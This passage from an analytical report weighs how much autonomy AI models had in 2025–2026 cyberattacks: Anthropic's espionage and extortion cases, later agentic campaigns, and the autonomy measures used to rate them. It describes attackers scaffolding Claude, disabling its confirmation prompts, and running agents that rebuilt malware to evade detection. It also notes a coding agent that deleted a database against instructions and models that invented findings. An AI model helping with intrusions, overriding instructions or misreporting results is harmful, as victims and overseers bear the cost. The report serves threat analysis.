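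### The corrections and the change of emphasis

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack speed in its web summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The two rates could differ by a factor of a thousand. The corrected rate still supports the argument that no person typed the commands, but it is not very remarkable for software. Ten copies of Claude that each make a request every three seconds will together make more than three a second, and will reach 5,000 in 25 minutes. The peak that Anthropic describes may therefore have been quite short.

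Anthropic has also worded the attribution in different ways, which its correction notice does not mention. In the full report, it states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation. In the web summary, it says it assesses this "with high confidence", and in its September 2026 report it refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The last phrase may reflect a change of style more than new doubts, because Anthropic uses "suspected" for state groups throughout that report's introduction. These differences do not affect the claim of autonomy.

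The changing description of the extortion campaign affects how far the disclosures can be relied on. In August 2025, OODA Loop quoted Klein as saying that Claude ran the campaign "end-to-end", while in November Anthropic said people were "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true, but the emphasis changed when Anthropic had a newer case to announce. The extortion campaign, first presented as the alarming development, became the baseline that made the espionage campaign look like an escalation. Anthropic wrote that human involvement was "much less frequent" in the espionage case, but it published a count of human decisions for that case only. The extortionist had apparently switched off Claude's requests for confirmation, while the spies had to approve several steps, so the ranking is less obvious than Anthropic suggests.

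Anthropic's use of terms has also shifted. It called the extortion case "vibe hacking", but in its September 2026 report it applied the term to criminals who give an AI a general goal and let it work until the task is complete, and it placed that group, GTG-50014, among its most autonomous cases. Klein's remarks varied within one week of November 2025. The Verge, in *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*, quotes him as saying that the attacks happened "literally with the click of a button", but he told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic". Anthropic's descriptions of particular steps are therefore better evidence than its summary phrases.

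### Support from outside the company

Anthropic says that it notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but The Record, CyberScoop and The Star quote none of them confirming an attack. The wide press coverage isn't independent confirmation, because reporters worked from Anthropic's documents and interviews. Some also introduced errors. CyberScoop wrote in its opening sentence that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic said that the group had targeted about 30 and breached a handful. The Wall Street Journal reported "as many as four" breaches, which VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* changed to four.

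MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry for the espionage campaign titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry describes the attacker as a "likely China nexus" group and places the operator's review of the stolen data before exfiltration, an order that Anthropic left unclear. But MITRE is interpreting Anthropic's account and adds no evidence of its own.

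Anthropic's later disclosures are somewhat more open. In September 2026 it published indicators for several newer groups, including network addresses the attackers had used, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint, but it published none for GTG-1002 or GTG-2002. It also noted that Microsoft had described the methods of one group, GTG-20006, in July 2026. GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation that compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to steal guests' data and deliver malware. The overlap with Microsoft's account suggests that Anthropic's investigators can recognise a real operation, which makes their earlier work slightly more credible. But Anthropic drew the connection itself, after Microsoft had published, and the overlap concerns how the attackers stole data and delivered malware, so it can't be used to check how much of the work AI did.

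### Which claims to accept

The claim that attackers were using language models to automate intrusion work by the autumn of 2025 is well supported, because Volexity and OpenAI reported it separately. The claim that humans played a role in the espionage campaign is also fairly well supported, because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate that role and outside experts accepted it. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, for example, told the press that "human orchestration still anchors key elements". It would be hard to argue that Anthropic invented the campaign, since it says it informed authorities and victims who could have contradicted it.

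The 80 to 90 percent figure depends on Anthropic's own account, as do the number of victims, the link to the Chinese state and the position of the approval points. Almost everything about the extortion campaign does too, including Claude's part in setting the ransoms. These claims may well be accurate, but there are reasons to suspect that the AI's real share of the work was lower than the company's estimate: the work that the operators did outside Claude, the work done by ordinary scanners, and Anthropic's interest in a striking story.

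Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often the spies rejected Claude's work, how often the extortionist stepped in, or how much of the planning the scaffold did. Anthropic could probably answer much of this from its logs. Finding out how the same attackers would have fared with conventional tools would require an experiment.

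## Measuring how autonomous the AI was

The most quoted figure about the espionage campaign is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the company doesn't define the work consistently. In its November report, Anthropic applies the estimate to "tactical operations" in one place and to "all tactical work" in another, and puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Total effort should include strategic decisions, such as which organisations to attack, but tactical work excludes them. If people did 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work and all of the strategic work, their share of the total was higher, unless the strategic work took almost no effort. According to the *Agentic AI system* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the group automated "80–90% of multi-stage intrusions". A reader could easily take this to mean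 that eight or nine out of ten break-ins ran without people, which Anthropic never claimed.

### What the percentage counts

Anthropic's two worked sequences allow a rough check. In the exploitation sequence, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude's share of the total time ranges from 86 percent, if the shortest AI run goes with the longest review, to 99 percent, if the longest run goes with the shortest review. In the database sequence, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes, which gives almost the same range. If longer runs needed longer reviews, which seems more natural, Claude's share was between 95 and 97 percent in both sequences.

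That is higher than Anthropic's own estimate. If "effort" means time, an AI share of 80 to 90 percent implies between 20 minutes and two and a half hours of human work alongside the three to ten hours of AI work in the two sequences. The sequences show only 7 to 30 minutes of human work, though entering targets and catching invented results could account for the difference. Time is also a strange measure of autonomy, because a faster model would score lower. If Claude had finished the one-hour run in 30 minutes and the operator had still taken ten minutes to review it, Claude's share would have fallen from 86 to 75 percent for the same work.

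Counting actions gives a result closer to the published figure of "80 to 90 percent". The exploitation sequence lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, so Claude's share is 88 percent. In the database sequence, its share is nine out of 11, or 82 percent. The match is probably a coincidence, because the number of actions depends on how finely whoever made the list divided the work. Counting requests to the model would push the share higher, to more than 99 percent for an attack that needed a thousand requests and six human decisions.

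By approvals, Claude's share is zero, because the operator gives the approval in both sequences.

| Measure | Claude's share in GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Working time in either sequence | 86 to 99 percent |
| Listed actions, exploitation sequence | 88 percent |
| Listed actions, database sequence | 82 percent |
| Approvals of exploitation and final exfiltration | 0 percent |
| Choice of organisations to attack | About 0 percent |
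| Choice of machines and accounts inside a network | Probably most; Anthropic gives no figure |

The first three rows are useful for estimating how much labour the attackers saved, but they are very weak evidence of who was in control. A general who orders an invasion does a tiny fraction of the work but is still the one who decided to invade.

### Four kinds of autonomy

Much of the disagreement about these campaigns comes from people using "autonomous" to mean different things. An AI can carry out steps without supervision, choose the methods, choose the targets, or set the aim of the operation. A vulnerability scanner carries out thousands of steps unsupervised but chooses almost nothing. A burglar hired to steal a particular painting chooses how to get in but not what to take. An AI told to make money by any criminal means would choose both its methods and its victims, but a person would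 still have set the aim.

The scores below are judgements from Anthropic's descriptions of particular steps, so they inherit the weaknesses of those descriptions.

| Kind of autonomy | GTG-2002, extortion | GTG-1002, espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out steps | Mostly AI, though with frequent human direction | Mostly AI |
| Choosing methods | Shared | Shared, with more of the detail left to the AI |
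| Choosing organisations to attack | Shared | Human |
| Choosing targets inside a network | Probably mostly AI | Mostly AI |
| Setting the aim | Human | Human |

Claude's autonomy in choosing methods was hard to score. The extortionist's instruction file and the spies' tools had already narrowed the options, but Claude still decided which flaw to exploit and how, and a programmer could not have scripted all of those choices in advance.

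Targets need two rows because Anthropic uses "target" for both organisations and machines. In the espionage campaign, Claude's "self-directed targeting" refers to lateral movement inside a network, but a reader could take it to mean that Claude chose which companies to attack.

The last row is the least uncertain. Claude's "profit plans" came closest to shaping an aim, since they may have suggested a kind of extortion that the criminal had not considered, but they compared ways of making money for someone who already wanted money. The AI in both campaigns therefore had a lot of operational autonomy but no visible autonomy over aims, which is consistent with the loose tool view.

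### The scaffold's share

Some of what looks like autonomy in the espionage campaign came from the scaffold, the software around Claude. In one paragraph Anthropic credits Claude with coordinating the attacks, and in the next it credits the scaffold. Anthropic also says that the scaffold adapted its requests to whatever it had discovered. This adaptation could have been very simple. A program that copies a database's address from one reply into a prewritten prompt is adapting, even though its programmer planned that step. But if a copy of Claude read the same reply and decided that the database was more promising than the mail server, the model made the choice.

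Credit for some functions is easier to divide between the AI and the attackers than credit for others. A language model retains information between sessions only if software stores it and supplies it again, so the campaign's persistence is mostly evidence of good programming by the attackers. The same is true of its work on many targets in parallel. Writing an exploit for a flaw discovered an hour earlier is better evidence of the AI's ability, because the attackers couldn't have prepared the exploit in advance.

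Investigators could also run the attackers' scaffold with a weaker model against a test network, then give Claude the same network with only a command line and a one-sentence instruction. If the weaker model did nearly as well, the scaffold accounted for most of the success. If Claude did nearly as well without the scaffold, the model did. Both attempts might well fail because the attack needed both a capable model and a good scaffold, in which case there would be no sensible way to divide the 80 to 90 percent between them.

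Without such an experiment, an investigator would need the scaffold's code and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases usually lack this kind of information because reporting is voluntary and the information can be sensitive. Anthropic may have the reasoning in its logs, but the scaffold's code belonged to the attackers.

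The extortionist had less custom software to decide what happened next, so Claude or the extortionist must have made more of those decisions. Claude may therefore have done more planning in the extortion campaign, even though Anthropic presents that campaign as the less autonomous of the two.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Two famous cases can't show how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, provides broader evidence. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected only accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques, so the sample leaves out some accounts banned in that period.

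The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods. ATT&CK sorts attacks into tactics, which are goals such as getting in or stealing passwords, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the version they used.

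Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these components. Risk formulas often multiply their components instead, which makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplying would give a score of zero even though the model has produced something dangerous. The researchers accept that the resulting score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

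The score doesn't measure autonomy either. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would score high on threat profile and impact even if its members typed every command themselves. GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, which presumably means it got full marks on every component, including those unrelated to how the group used Claude.

Accounts most often used AI for preparation. About 560 of them, or 67 percent, used it to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement predicted risk better than any other technique, and the accounts that used AI for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Four out of five accounts used Claude Code, but they scored about the same as those that used the chat interface, so having an agentic coding tool evidently doesn't make an attack autonomous.

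The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers were using AI somewhat more inside networks they had already entered, not simply for a wider range of tasks. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but account discovery, which means finding which user accounts exist on a compromised system, rose by 8.9 percent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

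GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles and several low-risk ones had more than 30. The number of techniques is also a weak indicator of skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, the least skilled attackers average about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let Claude chain techniques together and make decisions along the way. That is plausible, but they were explaining a single case whose details they already knew. To test the explanation, they would need to grade the scaffolds of many accounts without knowing the risk scores, then check whether higher grades came with higher scores.

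The study also can't show how common autonomous attacks are. Its sample contains only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and who left enough evidence to analyse. Attackers who did their lateral movement with another model, or by hand, don't appear among the 54. The study may also count asking Claude for advice about moving through a network the same as having Claude do it. The 6.5 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of these accounts that delegated lateral movement to Claude, as far as Anthropic could see. It has no clear relation to the share among attackers in general.

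The rise from 33 to 56 percent has similar problems. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. If Anthropic became better at noticing live intrusions, the later sample would look riskier even if attackers hadn't changed. The researchers also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, although GTG-1002 had several accounts. The scoring doesn't record how often a person had to approve something, which is the information most relevant to judging autonomy.

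### The gap in MITRE ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no entry for what made GTG-1002 unusual. It has identification numbers for scanning a network, stealing passwords and copying a database. The version they used had no number for an AI that links these steps into one attack, decides in real time where to go next and continues without human intervention. A scan gets the same number whether a person types the command, a script runs it on a timer or Claude decides to run it. A list of techniques therefore doesn't show who or what decided on each step, which matters when comparing the tool view with the agent view.

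MITRE's entry for the campaign has 26 rows of techniques, most of which begin with "the adversary used Claude Code". Claude itself appears as a capability that the group obtained and as a generator of documents. The row for automated collection comes closest to recording autonomy. It mentions data-gathering "without human direction", but that technique would also cover an ordinary script. Because this wording treats the AI as a tool from the start, the entry is not evidence that the AI was only a tool.

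The list of techniques also depends on who compiles it. Guru and colleagues count 30 for the same campaign and single out three as signs that it was agentic: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and packaging stolen data for removal. None of the three is in MITRE's entry. The difference may be because MITRE worked from published accounts, while Anthropic had the logs.

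The study proposes new categories that cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker's techniques were linked and who made the decisions. It mentions "autonomous selection of targets" among the behaviours that ATT&CK misses. Recording this would be valuable, but only if the category separates choosing organisations from choosing machines within their networks. Otherwise GTG-1002 would qualify because Claude chose targets inside networks that people had picked.

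One practical objection to the proposal is that defenders use ATT&CK to work out what to look for in their own systems, and a victim usually can't see who made a decision. Very fast, varied activity might suggest an AI, but it wouldn't show whether an operator had approved it. The AI company's logs are a much better source for that, but few defenders will ever see them.

*Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, objects that MITRE already has a separate catalogue for AI, ATLAS, and should develop that instead. ATLAS does change quickly, with releases now monthly (MITRE, 2026). One of its entries, reproduced in insidejob's *Deploy AI Agent*, comes fairly close to the missing category. It describes adversaries who give an agent its goals in an initial prompt and disable user interactions so that nothing blocks it. The extortionist's setup sounds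 similar. But the entry concerns agents launched inside the victim's environment, whereas Anthropic describes the spies' copies of Claude as working through the attackers' own testing machines.

ATT&CK has also changed. The study used version 18, but version 19 had already come out in April 2026, adding techniques called "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, adds more "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists AI prompt injection as one of the additions, though that technique concerns attacks on AI systems more than attacks by them. MITRE's release summary doesn't mention the orchestration of whole attacks, so the gap seems to have narrowed but not closed.

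### The registry's autonomy grades

The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue run by the security company Enkrypt AI, records autonomy directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue's 487 records and four grades of autonomy. The grade reflects the highest level of independent action the system showed during the event, regardless of what its maker advertises.

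The registry's lowest grade is "assistant", which it gives to EchoLeak, a demonstration that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data during an interaction the user had started. The next grade, "approval-gated copilot", is for systems in which a consequential action needs explicit confirmation. A "semi-autonomous" system takes several consequential actions without approval for each, but within a task that a user delegated. The example is a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. The "fully autonomous" example is Remoteli, a bot that kept choosing and publishing text in response to what it read, with no person checking its posts at the time.

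Applying these grades to the 2025 campaigns takes some judgement. The espionage campaign, GTG-1002, is semi-autonomous. Claude waited for permission before exploitation, which fits the approval-gated grade, but the registry grades the highest independence shown, and in Anthropic's database example Claude created a new account for later access without asking anyone. GTG-2002 is also semi-autonomous, since the criminal had apparently switched off the confirmation requests but was still supplying tasks and directions. It could qualify as fully autonomous if Claude regularly went from one victim to the next with nobody present. Anthropic's simulated session shows that the criminal wanted this, but not how often it happened.

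Giving both campaigns the same grade hides the differences in who chose the victims and where Claude had to stop. It also puts them in the same category as the Replit case, in which the agent acted against its user's instructions, because the grade measures how independently a system acts, not whether it obeys. Even a "fully autonomous" system may have no goal of its own, since a person can set up a bot like Remoteli and leave it to run.

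The grades are also somewhat subjective. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* page, software classifies each record before a curator reviews it. A second person later checked every label but could see the original answers, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of how often independent reviewers would agree.

They also warn against treating a higher grade as a sign of greater danger. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8 percent of the assistant cases and 54 percent of the fully autonomous ones. But many assistant cases were vulnerabilities reported before anyone was harmed, while more of the fully autonomous cases came to light because something had gone wrong. When the researchers adjusted the whole catalogue for how the events became public, the shares with real harm were 42 percent for assistants, 41 for approval-gated copilots,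 34 for semi-autonomous systems and 45 for fully autonomous ones.

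## Tracking the human role in the campaigns of 2026

In GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose which organisations to attack and approved break-ins, at least some uses of stolen passwords and the final choice of data. In 2026, some attackers stopped making several of these decisions themselves. Anthropic wrote in its September report on the hacking groups it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 that people had stayed in the loop "by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration". It also listed the decisions people kept: choosing targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results. Neither description includes approving break-ins beforehand.

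Some of Anthropic's case studies fit this summary better than others, partly because "setting the targets" can mean several things. An operator who types in a company's name has set a target. An operator who asks for online shops in Japan has set one only loosely, since something else has to pick the shops. A criminal who attacks whichever companies have leaked a password has hardly chosen a target. Anthropic selected the "most notable and novel" activity it had found, so the cases are evidence of how much some attackers delegated, but not of how much most did.

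### The group whose agents repaired its malware

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and companies in the drone industry. Spies usually have to replace malware once security products can detect it. The group's AI agents checked whether these products had flagged any of its tools, then altered and rebuilt each flagged tool until it went undetected. According to Anthropic, redeployment was also automatic.

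Deciding what to do about a detected tool used to require human judgement. A detection may mean that the victim has noticed the whole operation, and a cautious spy might withdraw instead of sending a new version. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents considered this. The operators had given them one condition to meet, so the AI could now decide how to repair a tool but not whether to continue the operation.

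The group ran its phishing in a similar way. AI workflows registered the domains, sent the emails and watched for victims, and the operator stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' instructions. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen logins and copied files from victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. Such copying is hard to reconcile with people "reviewing exfiltration", unless they reviewed it afterwards, as they may have done in GTG-1002.

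The claim about targets is better supported. Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision. Most of the victims also fit a consistent interest in Ukraine and drones. The hotel guests are a partial exception, because the group collected data from anyone who connected to the compromised Wi-Fi, then used it to focus on people of interest, such as Ukrainian officials.

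More automation didn't necessarily mean more damage. Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes" and reports that a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises it found.

### Research that continued while its owners were away

The operators of GTG-10007 were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and at least two of them were undergraduates. Anthropic describes their work as espionage and counts roughly fifty targets, including schools, retailers and government agencies. Parts of their system kept running while they were away, whereas activity in GTG-1002 had mostly followed office hours.

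Much of the unattended work was preparation. Agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, wrote code to exploit suspected flaws, and tested it on the group's own copies until it worked. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators had configured the search and kept the results for later use. They could leave the search running fairly safely because a failed test on their own copies wouldn't alert a victim.

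Anthropic's clearest example of AI working with no human in the loop is a set of 13 agents that this group ran on a schedule. They collected published web pages, such as American military contract postings and social media profiles. Anthropic describes the group's agents under the heading "Autonomous espionage", but these 13 did not break into networks.

The group's reconnaissance is more relevant to the choice of targets. The operators supplied sectors of interest, agents mapped the systems they found there, and each round of findings added targets for the next. Anthropic doesn't say whether the added targets were new organisations or more machines at the same ones. If they were new organisations, software was making some of the targeting decisions that GTG-1002's operators made themselves, though perhaps only about what to scan.

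People became more involved after a breach. According to Anthropic, the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, although their agents targeted organisations around the world. Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If both statements are exact, the agents took those records without hands-on work by an operator, which would be one of the more important facts in the report. Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion, so its wording may just be imprecise.

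### Criminals who left the details to the AI

GTG-50014 is a loosely connected set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then took login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts on Microsoft's cloud in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work".

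It gives no breakdown to support that phrase. For GTG-1002, Anthropic had described six phases and where people intervened. Here it doesn't explain what the affiliate did during the 34 hours or whether the agents ever waited for approval.

Anthropic adds that these operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the specifics to the AI. This weakens the human role even where an operator still approves some steps. One of GTG-1002's operators could tell Claude that a result looked wrong, but a criminal who doesn't know how the victim's systems work can probably judge only whether the data looks valuable.

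The choice of victims also fits Anthropic's summary poorly. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for that affiliate began with these or with a second stream of stolen credentials. A working key in its app could be enough to make a company a victim, and the 200 customers were hit because they shared a software provider. The AI should not be credited with choosing them, since an ordinary scanning program found the keys, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for easy victims before they had AI.

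People seem to have made the business decisions themselves. The affiliates put one victim's data on a public website to force a ransom payment, and ran a shop for stolen card records. One affiliate was extorting two companies and claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to them. In GTG-2002, a 2025 extortion campaign, Claude drew up profit plans and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic attributes the extortion in GTG-50014 to the operators, so the AI may have had less influence over how to make money than it did a year earlier.

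### Thirty AI companies and 42 political targets

Anthropic places two smaller operations beside GTG-50014 at the autonomous end of its range, but people clearly chose the kind of victim in both. GTG-50020 was a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, then turned to AI companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The campaign attacked about thirty companies in four days but never reached the model. The operator wrote a file for each target that defined the scope of the attack. A person no longer approved exploitation beforehand, because one unattended process both looked for weaknesses in live systems and exploited them.

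GTG-50029 was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations and published a service for looking up people connected with the targeted political movement. Nothing suggests that an AI made this political choice. Anthropic also describes the activist developing an attack tool with Claude and assigning tasks to agents, so the evidence that this campaign ran unattended is weaker than its grade implies.

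Several groups also partly automated the checking of results. GTG-1002's operators had needed to validate Claude's claims because it invented findings. GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding before adding it to a report, GTG-50029 had agents vet findings from different models, and GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence. Anthropic gives no error rates, so it's unclear how well these checks worked.

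### Campaigns without the strongest models

The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Across all seven kinds of misuse in the report, the only misuse it found on either was a case of distillation, in which somebody copies a model's abilities to train a rival. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Mythos, though it can count only the misuse it detects.

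Better scaffolds probably explain part of the change. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used publicly available ones such as PentAGI, so they didn't need to repeat the programming that GTG-1002's operators had done. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presents this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* more cautiously describes the result as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". This second description fits the evidence better because Anthropic found no entirely new attack techniques. We can't tell from these cases how much attackers would delegate to Mythos if they could use it freely.

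### Campaigns that other investigators found

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, documented the best example of a hacker who did very little. He found about two dozen copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents, that criminals had left exposed on the internet, and he watched the activity on them. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes one hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with over 100. Reuters identified the victims by reviewing the activity. The farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents. The public evidence on the 2025 campaigns included no such confirmation.

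The hacker's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so a hundred would have taken agents about 2,300 hours, or 96 days, but the campaign had been running for only a few weeks. One person could hardly have followed all this work closely. The agents also changed their approach when they got stuck. After finding no weakness in one company's main application, they looked for related systems, found a control panel and reported that they had broken in through it. Fagerland had previously believed that such hackers would need at least some human oversight, according to *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*.

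The hacker still directed the agents at e-commerce sites in four countries. Neither account explains who or what picked the individual sites. SharkNinja said its affected site contained only product support information, which a thief choosing targets carefully would probably have skipped. This suggests the hacker used an automatically generated list, but an ordinary search could have produced that list without any judgement by the AI.

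A campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, raises the same difficulty. The security company GreyNoise found that the attacker had used hundreds of agents to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in just under four hours, and later compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. As with GTG-1002's request rate, the speed rules out a person approving each break-in but doesn't show that an AI chose the steps. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* says the attacker probably used AI tools to compile the list of targets. That would be real help with targeting, although the attacker presumably chose organisations mainly because they used PaperCut.

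Microsoft reported in October that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used AI agents against the IT company ConnectWise and hundreds of other organisations. The group relied on ARTEX, a scaffold for security testing that works with any AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack*. Most attempts failed, but *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several cases the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

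Microsoft said that the agents could work around the clock "with little needed human interaction". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* also quotes the security firm Huntress, which saw the attackers go through ConnectWise's customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Huntress took this as a sign of "a script working from a target list". An AI may have had nothing to decide in that part of the campaign. In another part, the attackers made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords. All of them failed, almost 98 percent because of lockouts. An attentive person would probably have given up sooner, so removing the human didn't always help the attackers.

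People still closely directed much of the hacking done with AI. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes three cases that the security company TrendAI investigated. In one, 44 agents put at least 19 organisations through the same process and wrote a report on each in the same format. In the other two, people ran the attacks and used AI to plan or to write tools. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV that state hackers experimenting with AI were "still far away from the best humans".

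Other disclosures have too little detail to separate the humans' role from the AI's. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* reports that criminals using AI agents compromised 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records, according to the Israeli company Gambit Security. It does not report who picked the companies or approved the thefts.

### Google's claim of a fully automated attack

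In April 2026, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In September, Google had still not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish (eSecurity Planet, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*). In one of Google's cases that month, agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their own troubleshooting. But the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before assembling the agents, which then followed prepared playbooks (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*).

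On 16 November, Google announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". It had found a system it calls exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system watches for updates to widely used software, works out which flaw an update repairs, then writes and launches an exploit, all without human approval. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe no person was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

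Google itself makes a narrower claim, which Otto also quotes, that attackers managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", meaning finding a way in and using it. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but that doesn't show they ran unattended. NDTV points out that Google hasn't established that the stolen data on the server came from the system's exploits, hasn't said how many victims there were, and sells AI products for defence.

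Somebody had also set the system up. A configuration file included instructions for the user on where to enter access keys for AI models. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, and it's hard to see why a program that reacts to software updates would target French sites in particular unless a person had set it to do so. "Fully automated" therefore seems to mean that nobody approved the individual attacks.

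Even the claim to be first is uncertain, because Fagerland described the Cairn intrusions, which began in September, as running from start to finish without human intervention. The same November report predicts sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, so Google's analysts evidently expect something more advanced. The magazine adds that the FBI had warned the previous week about the growing use of ARTEX. The warning supports the claim that such scaffolds are spreading, but doesn't establish how closely the attackers supervised them.

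### The decisions that people gave up

The table rates these campaigns by the four kinds of autonomy. Its entries are judgements based on the published descriptions, some of which give very little detail. For target selection, it covers only the choice of organisations to attack, because AI was already choosing most of the machines and accounts inside victims' networks in 2025.

| Campaign | Carrying out steps | Choosing methods | Choosing organisations | Setting the aim |
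|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Mostly AI, partly under direction | Shared | Human | Human |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | Mostly AI in research and collection, shared in intrusions | Shared | Human by sector, possibly with automatic additions | Human |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Nearly all AI in one operation | Mostly AI | Shared with scanning software | Human |
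| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | Mostly AI | Shared | Human | Human |
| GTG-50029, political activist | Mostly AI | Shared | Human | Human |
| PaperCut campaign | Mostly AI and scripts | Shared | Users of one program, on a list probably made with AI | Human |
| Storm-0940 | Mostly AI and scripts | Shared | A target list of unknown origin | Human |
| Cairn campaign | Nearly all AI | Mostly AI | Human by type and country, individual choice unknown | Human |
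| CyberStrikeAI, the 44 agents | Mostly AI | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably human |
| exploit_agent | AI for finding and exploiting flaws, later stages unclear | Mostly AI | Probably a human preference for French sites | Human |

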